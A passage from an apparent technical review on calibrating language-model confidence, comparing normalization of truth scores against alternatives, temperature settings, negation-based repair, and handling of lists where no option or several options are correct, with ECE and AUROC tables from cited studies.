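On ARC, the normalized score was worse calibrated than the stated confidence for all three models, although its AUROC was higher. ARC was the easiest dataset for all three, with accuracies between 73% and 83%.

Qwen3-32B fits the same pattern. Normalization worsened its ECE on TriviaQA, where the raw scores were already fairly well calibrated, and improved it on BioASQ, where they were not. Because DINCo can only lower a score, it helps a very overconfident model but can make a slightly overconfident one underconfident.

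Overconfidence depends strongly on question difficulty. Michael and colleagues found that their 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But almost all the models were underconfident on the two easiest question sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, and they were overconfident on logic puzzles. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the chance of being right was 9.6%. Normalization should therefore help most on hard questions, and results on those may not hold for easy ones.

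Three other results limit what one can expect:

- The poor result for Qwen 2.5-3B, mentioned earlier, held at every temperature that Hedna and colleagues tried. The raw truth scores may have been even worse.
- On the partly open-ended question set described earlier, Llama 3.2-3B's normalized ECE of 0.173 was only slightly better than the 0.195 of its stated confidence. AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.625. With multiple-choice questions throughout, ECE had fallen from 0.170 to 0.065.
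- The full DINCo method's ECE of 0.408 on Gemma 2-2B, also mentioned earlier, compares with 0.141 for the simpler normalized score. On the other three models, its ECE was between 0.101 and 0.117, and its AUROC was higher than the simpler score's by 0.04 to 0.07. But DINCo chose its answers differently, so the two methods were not scoring the same ones.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not have this problem with Gemma-3-4B, a newer model from the same family, so the failure may be specific to the older model or to how Hedna and colleagues ran the method.

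The number of alternatives also affects ECE. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) varied the number of answer options and found that, for models with fewer than a billion parameters, more options lowered calibration error because confidence fell faster than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first, so the error grew, then levelled off after 15 to 20 options. Two datasets that had seemed to differ greatly in calibration gave almost the same results once they had equal numbers of options. An ECE measured on four-option questions is therefore a poor guide to the ECE with ten generated distractors.

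### The temperature setting

Hedna and colleagues' formula includes a temperature, τ, and the paper gives it in two forms. In the main text, the share of an answer with truth score p is

exp(p / τ) / (sum of exp(score / τ) over all the alternatives).

An appendix applies the same function to the logarithms of the scores. Because exp((ln p) / τ) equals p to the power 1/τ, the share becomes

p^(1/τ) / (sum of score^(1/τ) over all the alternatives).

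With τ = 1, this is plain joint normalization. A lower temperature gives the leading answer a larger share, and a higher one makes the shares more even. For scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the leading answer gets a share of 0.62 at τ = 0.7, 0.50 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at τ = 3.

Only the appendix version fits the results. Hedna and colleagues used τ = 3 for Llama 3.1-8B. In the main-text version, the highest possible share comes from an answer that scores 1 while all four distractors score 0:

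exp(1/3) / (exp(1/3) + 4) = 1.396 / 5.396 = 0.26.

The model was right on 64.6% of the questions. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the accuracy, so if no score exceeded 0.26, ECE would be at least 0.38, but the reported ECE was 0.120. With three distractors, as on a four-option question, the ceiling rises only to 0.32, which is still much too low. The main-text version also treats scores of 0.01 and 0.0001 as almost identical, although one is a hundred times the other. Implementations should use the logarithms.

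The table gives the ECE at each temperature, with the chosen setting in bold.

| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.170 | 0.256 | 0.251 | 0.225 |
| Raw P(True) | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.248 | – |
| τ = 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.255 | 0.172 | 0.270 |
| τ = 0.7 | **0.065** | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.234 |
| τ = 1.0 | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| τ = 1.5 | 0.169 | **0.141** | **0.154** | 0.153 |
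| τ = 3.0 | 0.247 | 0.143 | 0.245 | **0.120** |

A poorly chosen temperature τ can cancel the benefit of normalization. Llama 3.2-3B did worse with τ = 1.5 or τ = 3 than with no normalization. The best setting for Llama 3.1-8B was the worst one for Llama 3.2-3B, so a temperature that works for one model may not work for another, even a closely related one.

Hedna and colleagues describe their method as label-free, meaning that it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. But they chose each model's temperature after preliminary runs, and the chosen value has the lowest ECE in every column. Computing ECE requires labels, so they almost certainly relied on labels to choose the temperatures, and someone without labels could not have made these choices. The risk of overfitting is small, because they picked each model's temperature from only five values and used it for all four datasets.

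The fair comparison for a label-free method uses τ = 1, which gives the plain ratio. At that setting, the average ECE over the four models was 0.155, compared with 0.120 at the chosen temperatures and 0.226 for the stated confidence. About two thirds of the gain over stated confidence therefore remains without tuning. The plain ratio also beat raw P(True) on all three models with a raw figure.

### Fitting the scores to labelled answers

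Someone who has answers labelled right or wrong can correct the scores directly, without using alternatives. Temperature scaling, which is a different operation from the temperature above, divides the logit of each score by a constant T fitted to those labelled answers. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. Platt scaling fits a curve with two constants instead of one.

Hedna and colleagues fitted both methods on 1,600 labelled answers at a time and tested them on the remaining 400. Each cell of the table gives ECE, then AUROC.

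| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.170, 0.510 | 0.256, 0.558 | 0.251, 0.600 | 0.225, 0.684 |
| Stated confidence, temperature-scaled | 0.047, 0.504 | 0.047, 0.550 | 0.047, 0.583 | 0.080, 0.681 |
| Normalized score | 0.065, 0.694 | 0.141, 0.650 | 0.154, 0.675 | 0.120, 0.718 |
| Normalized score, temperature-scaled | 0.029, 0.692 | 0.037, 0.647 | 0.059, 0.664 | 0.108, 0.716 |

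On ECE alone, temperature scaling beat normalization for every model, with almost no computation. But it can't improve the ranking, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. AUROC fell slightly because the program fitted T separately for each part of the data.

For Llama 3.2-3B, the low ECE means little because the scores barely vary. The fitted T was 17.6, which squeezed every score between 0.44 and 0.56. Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.021 with scores between 0.56 and 0.61, all close to the model's overall accuracy of 58%. These scores are nearly as uninformative as the constant ones in the first section's example. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and plot the distribution of the scores alongside ECE.

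The last row of the table suggests using both methods, with normalization to improve the ranking and fitting to correct the level. The combination had a lower ECE and a better Brier score than normalization alone for all four models.

Hedna and colleagues did not report temperature scaling of raw P(True), which would be the most useful comparison. For Llama 3.2-3B, temperature scaling would have left AUROC at about 0.673, which is 0.021 below that of the normalized score. If it also reduced ECE to a similar level, normalization would improve ranking only slightly for someone with labels, and would require four extra truth scores per question. In the DINCo comparisons, AUROC rose by an average of 0.05, so the benefit may depend on the model and the quality of the distractors.

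Hedna and colleagues mainly wanted to use normalized scores as training targets. After training with their method, SECL, a model can state a better confidence without scoring any distractors. On a stream of 2,000 questions, SECL reached an ECE of 0.050 to 0.110, lower than the normalized score's for all four models, but its AUROC was worse by 0.075 to 0.154. When the four datasets came in the reverse order, SECL's ECE was higher than the normalized score's for every model, so the trained model was not reliably better calibrated than the scores it was trained on.

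### Why multiple-choice accuracy stays the same

When a program chooses the highest-scoring option from a list, normalization can't change its choice, because dividing all the scores for one question by the same total keeps them in the same order. Adding a temperature doesn't change the choice either, because raising scores to a positive power also preserves their order.

For example, when Li and colleagues scored three labels in separate questions, the highest-scoring label matched the reference label on 63.8% of the items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. Dividing each item's scores by their total would not change either figure. The accuracy gaps in the previous section between separate questions and lists arose because the two procedures produce different raw scores.

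This argument requires the same total for every option. DINCo's contradiction weights compare each distractor with the main claim, so if a program treated each option in turn as the main claim, the totals would differ and the order could change. This doesn't happen in normal use, because DINCo fixes the answer before it computes any weights.

Normalization can change accuracy if the system can leave questions unanswered. Suppose the options for one question score 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and those for another score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. By raw score, the system is more confident about the second question. After normalization, the leading option's share is 0.82 on the first question and 0.27 on the second, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 answers only the first. Normalization keeps the same leading option within each question but changes which questions the system answers. If AUROC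 has risen, the remaining answers should usually be more accurate.

### When the verdict on a single claim changes

Normalizing a claim's score against the score of its negation can change whether a program accepts the claim. Suppose the program accepts claims that score above 0.5. If it uses the raw score p, it accepts the claim when p is above 0.5. If it uses a normalized score from any of the three formulas, it accepts the claim when p is above q, the raw score of the negation.

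The table applies both tests to ten invented claims, five true and five false, scored by a model that leans toward "yes".

| Claim | True? | p | q | Raw verdict | p / (p + q) | Repaired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.40 | accept | 0.70 | accept |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.55 | accept | 0.62 | accept |
| 3 | yes | 0.85 | 0.60 | accept | 0.59 | accept |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | accept | 0.53 | accept |
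| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.75 | accept | 0.48 | reject (wrong) |
| 6 | no | 0.80 | 0.90 | accept (wrong) | 0.47 | reject |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.85 | accept (wrong) | 0.45 | reject |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.90 | accept (wrong) | 0.40 | reject |
| 9 | no | 0.65 | 0.60 | accept (wrong) | 0.52 | accept (wrong) |
| 10 | no | 0.30 | 0.95 | reject | 0.24 | reject |

Normalization raises accuracy from six out of ten to eight. It corrects the verdicts on claims 6, 7 and 8 but makes the verdict on claim 5 wrong, because the model scored that claim's negation too high.

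Raising the threshold on the raw score to 0.75 would also get eight verdicts right, without scoring any negations. But finding that threshold requires labelled claims, or at least a good estimate of how many claims are true. Normalization estimates the model's bias toward "true" separately for each claim, which helps if the bias varies between claims but introduces errors if the model handles negation badly.

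Whether normalization raises accuracy also depends on the mistakes a model was making before. Braun found that prompts that pushed models toward "no" lowered accuracy on one set of contract questions, where only 9 answers (2%) had been false positives. Such a prompt raised accuracy on another set, where 40 answers (48%) had been false positives. Normalizing the scores of a yes-leaning model also turns acceptances into rejections, so it can raise accuracy only a little when the model was accepting few false claims. For a model that leans toward "no", normalization turns some rejections into acceptances.

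A verdict can change only when both scores are on the same side of 0.5. If p is above 0.5 and the repair rejects the claim, q must be at least as large as p, so it is above 0.5 too. The same reasoning applies below 0.5. Counting these pairs gives an upper limit on the number of changed verdicts and requires no labels.

Li and colleagues' 480 pairs show how much this limit varies:

| | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Verdicts that could change |
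|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 4 | 196 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated percentages | 47 | 10 | 11.9% |

For Jev, the repair could raise or lower accuracy by at most 6.7 percentage points. The limit is much higher for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, but the repair probably changes far fewer verdicts than that limit allows. When the model answers "no" to both the claim and its negation, the raw verdict is to reject the claim, and the repair changes that verdict only if the claim scored higher than its negation. For example, for the label "entailment", the model gave the claim an average of 0.11 and its negation 0.42, so most of those claims would still be rejected.

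### Few direct measurements of accuracy

Few published studies measure how this repair changes accuracy on single claims. Li and colleagues did not report accuracy after a repair. Burns and colleagues gained about 5% by shifting the threshold, as described earlier, but that correction applied to a whole dataset and used no negated claims. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite an older method, maieutic prompting, that improved factual accuracy by selecting claims whose truth values stayed coherent when the claims were negated, rather than by repairing their scores.

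In the most direct test, the forecasting study by Paleka and colleagues described earlier, repairing a model's forecasts made them more consistent but no more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, treats the model's forecasts on related questions as prices in a betting market. It then replaces them with the prices that would give a trader betting against the model the largest guaranteed profit.

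For a question and its negation, this calculation reduces to the log-odds formula. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a candidate winning an election and 0.7 to anyone else winning, the repaired forecasts are 0.40 and 0.60. The program can also handle other relations, such as the rule that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

The lack of improvement is surprising because more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For some relations, including the rule for conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and the Brier score was above 0.9. A likely explanation is that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Forcing a weaker model's answers to agree doesn't give it the knowledge that makes a better model accurate, and it lets errors on related questions affect the original forecast.

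The forecasting models dated from 2024, and newer models may need less repair. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly one. If they sum to exactly one, p is above q whenever p is above 0.5, so the repair changes nothing. In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* found that two of seven frontier models followed the averaging law described in the first section to within about 2 percentage points. Three others had persistent violations that varied from item to item, so no single correction could remove them. The paper did not test a repair.

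GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, appear to be the strongest models with a published comparison of raw and jointly normalized scores. Normalization greatly reduced their ECE, but the questions were meant to be hard for them, and overconfidence is usually greatest on hard questions. It is unknown whether the 2026 frontier models would gain as much.

Models trained to follow instructions or to reason pose another difficulty. Müller and colleagues examined 685,000 long answers to science and math questions from up to 20 openly available models. They compared four measures of confidence, including P(True), and found that only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues did not test joint normalization,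 but it would probably do little for truth scores that are equally extreme. If a wrong answer scores 0.99 and its three rivals score 0.01 each, normalization lowers the wrong answer's score only to 0.97.

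## What normalization hides when no option is correct, or several are

Joint normalization makes the scores sum to one, which erases any information in their original total. These three sets of raw scores all give shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Raw scores | Total | What the total suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.8 | The model accepts more than can be true, if the options are exclusive |
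| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | The model moderately favors the first option |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | The model probably favors an answer outside the list |

The scores in the last set leave 0.6 for unlisted answers if the model is coherent. If all three listed options are false, the raw scores are good, with a summed squared error of 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.06. Normalization raises the error to 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375. The squared-error guarantee for averaging doesn't apply because it assumes that exactly one option is true. No other normalization formula would do much better, since any three scores that sum to one have a summed squared error of at least 1/3 when all three options are false.

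If the first option is true, however, normalizing lowers the error from 0.66 to 0.375. Whether to normalize therefore depends on whether the list contains the right answer, which you can't tell from the normalized scores.

### Lists without a right answer

List scoring has the same problem, because the scores sum to one whatever is in the list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, October 2026) tested three models that return probabilities over listed options: Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The questions came from three datasets: MetaTool (which software tool suits a request), HotpotQA (which passages support the answer to a question) and ECtHR (which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state violated).

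Munot left every correct option out of the lists. Some lists contained random options from the same dataset, and others contained the question's own wrong options. The table gives the average probability of the top option.

| Options in the list | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MetaTool, the question's own | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
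| HotpotQA, the question's own | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ECtHR, the question's own | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An even split over ten options would give each 0.1. The last row is the most worrying because it covers 153 real cases in which the state had violated none of the listed articles, so nobody had to remove anything.

Jev and d1 answered every list. GPT-6 Luna can refuse, and it refused 46% of the lists of random options, so its averages cover only the lists it answered. Munot varied one refused request and found that the model answered once the list included a fitting passage. A refusal may therefore mean that nothing in the list fits, but the model gives no reason for refusing and also refused about 4% of other lists.

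As explained earlier, a list score can be read as a probability conditional on the right answer being in the list. Read that way, these probabilities can be reasonable, because one wrong option can be a much better guess than the others. But 0.83 is not the chance that the option is true.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model answering a multiple-choice question may pick the best of several options it would accept. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked the model about each option separately. On general exam questions, GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong options and Llama 3 70B only 42%. For four open models, the probability of "Yes" for the strongest wrong option was 84% to 99% of that for the right one. But this comparison exaggerates the similarity,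 because it includes only the wrong options that the model had accepted.

In another test, they replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the model it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time.

Newer models do better when the instructions mention that there may be no correct option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option math questions. They told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid and warned them that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose an option 9.9% of the time, GPT-5 11.6%, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% and GPT-4.1-nano 52.2%.

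Lack of knowledge explains little of this. On questions that each model had solved in every earlier run, GPT-5 still chose an invalid option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. The rates may be higher outside math, since GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option on 14.4% of the math questions but on 46.5% of a smaller set from many subjects.

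Without a hint, models almost never point out that no option is correct. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right option from questions about videos and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On two datasets, no model pointed out the missing answer more than 2.4% of the time. The prompt asked for an option's letter, so the format may partly explain this result. An ordinary list question likewise asks for a choice without hinting that every option may be wrong.

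### What a low or high total can mean

Separate scoring at least allows the total to reveal a missing answer. Before Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured Qwen3-8B's totals on trivia questions, they worked out what three explanations of its errors would predict:

- If the model recognizes when it lacks knowledge, totals should be near one for right answers and near zero for wrong ones.
- If the model is suggestible, totals should be higher for wrong answers.
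- If the model's errors are confident misconceptions, totals should look similar for right and wrong answers.

The results, described in the first section, fit a mixture of the first two. Many wrong answers had totals near zero, but a long tail of high totals made the average higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A substantial share of the right answers also had totals above one, perhaps because the model guessed well. GPT-4.1 showed the same overall tendency on SimpleQA, as did models scoring claims from biographies.

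GPT-4.1's answer of "17 years" to the earlier question about the mufti illustrates the long tail. The model gave this answer a truth score of 0.85. The correct answer, "three years", scored 0.90, as did "11 years". The weighted total over ten answers was 6.19, so the repaired score for "17 years" was 0.14. Here the high total correctly indicated a guess, but in other cases the same total could have a different cause.

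| Total | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| Well below one | The right answer is missing; the question assumes something false; the model leans toward "no" |
| About one | The model has the right answer; it has a misconception; two errors cancel out |
| Well above one | The model leans toward "yes"; it is suggestible; several options are correct; some options are duplicates |

Li and colleagues found that truth scores can have a low total even when no option is missing. Their questions stated that exactly one of three labels applied, yet Qwen3.8-27B often answered "no" to both a label and its negation. The word "not" explained only part of this, because the model also gave too little probability to the negation when the question phrased it as "either" of the other two labels.

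The same model can err the other way on a different task. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) asked a separate yes/no question about each of 28 emotions, of which usually only one or two applied to a text. Jev, Qwen3.8-27B and a small Gemma model all answered "yes" too readily, with an expected calibration error between 0.119 and 0.168. If nearly all of that error came from scores that were too high, the 28 scores for a text added up to between three and five more than they should have, on average.

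A total is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the model's usual total on similar questions with one right answer. On Li and colleagues' labels, a total of 0.7 would be unusually low for Jev but normal for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Never dividing by less than one

Wang and Stengel-Eskin made DINCo never divide by less than one, to handle cases where the model considers none of the alternatives true. The rule leaves scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 unchanged, so if all three options are false, the summed squared error stays at 0.06 instead of rising to 0.375.

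The rule works less well when the raw scores are inflated. Suppose the underlying probabilities of three options are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with 0.6 for unlisted answers, and a bias multiplies every score by 4.5. The raw scores are then 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. DINCo divides them by their sum, 1.8, so the first option gets 0.5 instead of 0.2.

If the bias multiplies the scores by only 2.5, they become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their total is one, which does not reveal the bias, so DINCo leaves them unchanged and the first option's score is again 0.5. Whenever the raw total is one or more, the normalized scores sum to one and leave no probability for an unlisted answer.

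DINCo's rule has a different drawback when the list is complete and the model is biased toward answering "no". If the bias halves underlying probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the raw scores are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. Plain division by the sum restores the first option to 0.8, while DINCo's rule leaves it at 0.4. The rule therefore makes sense for generated distractors, which may omit the right answer, but plain division is better when the options are certain to include it.

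### A possible third answer between true and false

Even a choice between "True" and "False" may hide how well a model can estimate a claim's probability. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev 365 questions about propositions whose exact probability followed from the text, for example from a count. When Porcedda asked a yes/no question, Jev's probability was off by 0.08 on average. When Jev had to choose between "True" and "False", it was off by 0.24, mainly because it gave "True" too much probability.

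Porcedda's explanation is that Jev divides its probability between true (T), false (F) and uncertain (U), and that the choice format drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest:

reported probability of "True" = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U).

In Porcedda's example, T is 0.400, U is 0.367 and F is 0.233. Jev leaves out U and divides T by T + F, so it reports 0.632. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept this proposition, even though its probability is only 0.4. Reversing the rescaling cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.12.

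The distortion is better established than its cause. Porcedda inferred the uncertain part, rather than observing it directly, from Jev's answers on a ten-level scale of truth, using a formula fitted to the same questions. The formula also subtracts the whole uncertain part from the probability of "False", although every proposition in the dataset was either true or false, with a known probability. Another curve that lowers high probabilities might work equally well. The simplest remedy is to ask Jev a yes/no question instead.

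### When a claim and its negation both fail

A claim and its exact negation can't both be false, but two sentences that look like a claim and its negation can both be wrong. For example, "The company has recalled its faulty heaters" and "The company has not recalled its faulty heaters" both presuppose that some heaters were faulty. If none were, neither sentence describes the situation.

Suppose a model rightly rejects both sentences, with scores of 0.10 and 0.15. The ratio turns these into 0.40 and 0.60, so a program would report that the company has probably failed to recall its faulty heaters. The average and the log-odds formula also put the second sentence slightly above one half. DINCo's rule would keep both scores low, but they would then be incoherent if the heaters were faulty.

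Putting "It is false that" in front of the claim gives a negation that, on the usual reading, is true when no heater was faulty. However, the models in JevBench handled such templates badly. A safer set has three alternatives: the company had faulty heaters and recalled them, it had faulty heaters and did not recall them, or it had no faulty heaters. Exactly one of these must be true. Open questions can also rest on a false assumption. If someone never won a Nobel Prize, the proposed answer to "In what year did she win the Nobel Prize?" and all its distractors are wrong.

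A low total would be a useful warning here, but only if the model recognizes the false presupposition. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five strengths, and 37% to 70% for the strongest queries. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by a few points but made models less likely to give a neutral answer. The study graded written answers, so it's unclear how often the same models would give high truth scores to claims with false presuppositions.

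An engineer can score the presupposition as a separate claim, but a low score is ambiguous too. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that methods for catching false presuppositions consistently made models worse at answering questions whose presuppositions were true. The main cause was the fact-checking step, which often rejected presuppositions it couldn't verify. A program that withholds an answer whenever the presupposition scores low would reject many good questions about obscure subjects.

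### Confident misconceptions

Suppose a model gives 0.96 to a popular myth, 0.03 to the truth and 0.01 to another wrong answer. These scores already sum to 1, so normalization doesn't change them. On another question, the model might give 0.96 to the right answer and 0.03 and 0.01 to two wrong ones. No formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases. Scoring the negation of the myth doesn't help if the model gives it 0.04, because that score and the myth's 0.96 also sum to 1.

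Misconceptions don't explain all of Qwen3-8B's errors on trivia. If they did, the totals for right and wrong answers would have looked similar, but their averages differed. A misconception could still be behind a particular wrong answer.

Llama 3.2-3B probably still got the good TruthfulQA results described earlier because this small model often gave fairly high scores to both the myth and the truth, which raises the total. If a model scores the myth high and the truth very low, the total doesn't reveal the error.

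Clues to a misconception may appear outside the scores, in the model's reasoning text. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the reasoning text expressed uncertainty, even though the errors often led to confident conclusions. Without such clues, finding a misconception takes evidence from an outside source, such as a document or a person who knows the subject.

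### When several options are correct

When more than one option can be correct, the options' probabilities add up to the expected number of correct ones. Four coherent scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 total 2.0, so about two options are likely to be correct. Joint normalization turns these scores into 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 then rejects all four.

The same limit applies to list scores. At most four options can reach 0.25, and two can reach 0.5 only if each gets exactly half the probability. Even if the correct options split the probability equally, each one's share would depend on how many others were also correct.

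Munot found that the models don't split the probability evenly. One HotpotQA question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Its list of ten passages includes one with each player's date of birth, and a reader needs both to answer. The models were instructed to choose every supporting passage, but all three models gave Rubin's passage at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07.

To see whether differences in content explained such gaps, Munot also made lists of five identical copies of one correct option and rotated them through every position. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest correct option, in percentage points.

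| Correct options | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different tools (MetaTool) | 74 | 55 | 55 |
| Two different passages (HotpotQA) | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Two to four different articles (ECtHR) | 58 | 57 | 61 |
| Five copies of a tool | 18 | 77 | 79 |
| Five copies of a passage | 26 | 69 | 75 |
| Five copies of an article | 17 | 37 | 51 |

Each copy should have received 0.2. With d1 and GPT-6 Luna, the first copy in the list scored highest in 76% to 98% of answers, so position alone can produce gaps as large as those between different options. Jev divided identical copies much more evenly, so position probably explains less of its large gaps between different correct options.

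A low share therefore doesn't mean that the model scores an option as wrong. When Munot removed the top correct tool from the MetaTool lists, Jev's average probability for the other correct tool rose from 0.11 to 0.71.

The models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the original lists. But in 28% to 50% of those well-ranked lists, at least one correct option received less than 1/n, the share each of the n options would get if the model had no preference.

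Such uneven shares make thresholds unreliable. TypeSafe, the company that developed Jev, uses a threshold of 0.25 in an example with two correct options out of three. Munot tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and kept the best one for each model and dataset, which requires knowing the correct answers. The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08 and selected exactly the correct options in only 34% to 64% of lists.

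Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids the forced split and keeps information about how many options are correct, but the scores were not good enough to use it reliably. With the best threshold, they identified the exact set of correct options in 24% to 54% of cases, which was worse than list scoring in eight of nine comparisons. Yes/no scores above 0.1 were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 to 0.18.

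### Open questions with several answers

Some questions have several correct answers even without a list of options, such as "Name one person who won this award in the 1990s". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions in each subject area follow the same templates. The table gives accuracy and average confidence for Llama-3.1-70B.

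| Correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Self-consistency | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |

The model was right more often when there were more correct answers, but its self-consistency fell because its samples were spread across those answers. This drop was larger for models with more knowledge. From one correct answer to six, self-consistency fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model and 5.6 points for an 8B model from the same family.

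P(True) hardly changed, because it measures whether an answer is correct, not whether it is the only correct one. Joint normalization would probably remove this advantage. If the generated distractors are also correct, a good model gives them high scores too, so the total rises and the main answer's share falls. DINCo's score could fall for two reasons, because it averages this share with self-consistency, which can also drop when several answers are correct. Its contradiction weights would help only if the entailment model recognized that two different winners can both be correct. The MACE paper did not test joint normalization of truth scores.

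They tested a related fix on generation probabilities by sampling several answers and adding up the model's unnormalized probabilities of generating them. The sum is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, even if several of them are correct. On the full mixture of questions, this sum had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for self-consistency and 0.667 for P(True). Normalizing the probabilities before adding them gave every question a score of exactly one, so the AUROC was 0.500, the level of chance.

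## When to add a "none of these" option, and how

A none-of-these option is true exactly when all the other alternatives are false, so adding one makes any list exhaustive. A list needs one unless logic or the question's design already guarantees that an alternative is true.

| Alternatives | Is one of them certain to be true? | Add the option? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its exact negation | Yes, by logic | No |
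| The options of a checked exam question | Yes, by construction | No |
| Answers the model generated | No, the right one may not have come up | Yes |
| Candidates from a search, such as passages or software tools | No, the search may have missed the right one | Yes |
| Answers to a question that may have no answer | No | Yes |

When the only alternative to a claim is its exact negation, adding a third option can only do harm. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three models on logic questions with the answers "True" and "False". When the prompt also offered "Unknown", accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice exams. Choosing "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't settle the question, while choosing "none of these" means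 the listed answers are all wrong, but either option can take probability away from a right answer.

The answer options in an exam question are exhaustive only if none have been removed. If a program drops some to shorten the prompt, the remaining options may not include the correct answer, so the list needs a "none of these" option.

Rewording the answers can also make a list exhaustive. "Before 1980", "1980 to 1989" and "1990 or later" cover every birth year, so the list doesn't need a "none of these" option, though the answer is less specific.

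If a question may have no answer, it helps to list that possibility as a separate alternative. For example, if the question is what year someone won a Nobel Prize, "she never won one" can be an alternative, and "none of these" then covers only the years not listed.

A "none of these" option makes sense only if answers are right or wrong, rather than better or worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an exam question that asks what to call an unborn vertebrate with the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus". If "None of the above" replaces it, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes defensible. With GPT-4o's help, they judged the option suitable for an average of 73% of the questions in science and math subjects, but only 50% in the social sciences.

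### Four ways to add it

Suppose three answers have raw truth scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4.

The most common method is list scoring with "None of these" added to the prompt as another answer. If the four answer letters get probabilities of 0.18, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.54, and other tokens get the remaining 0.10, dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.90 gives shares of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60. These shares match the raw scores only because the example assumes a coherent model.

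Another method is to score "None of these answers is correct" as a claim of its own, in a separate yes/no question that shows the answers. If its truth score is n, then

share of an answer = score / (total + n)

share of none-of-these = n / (total + n).

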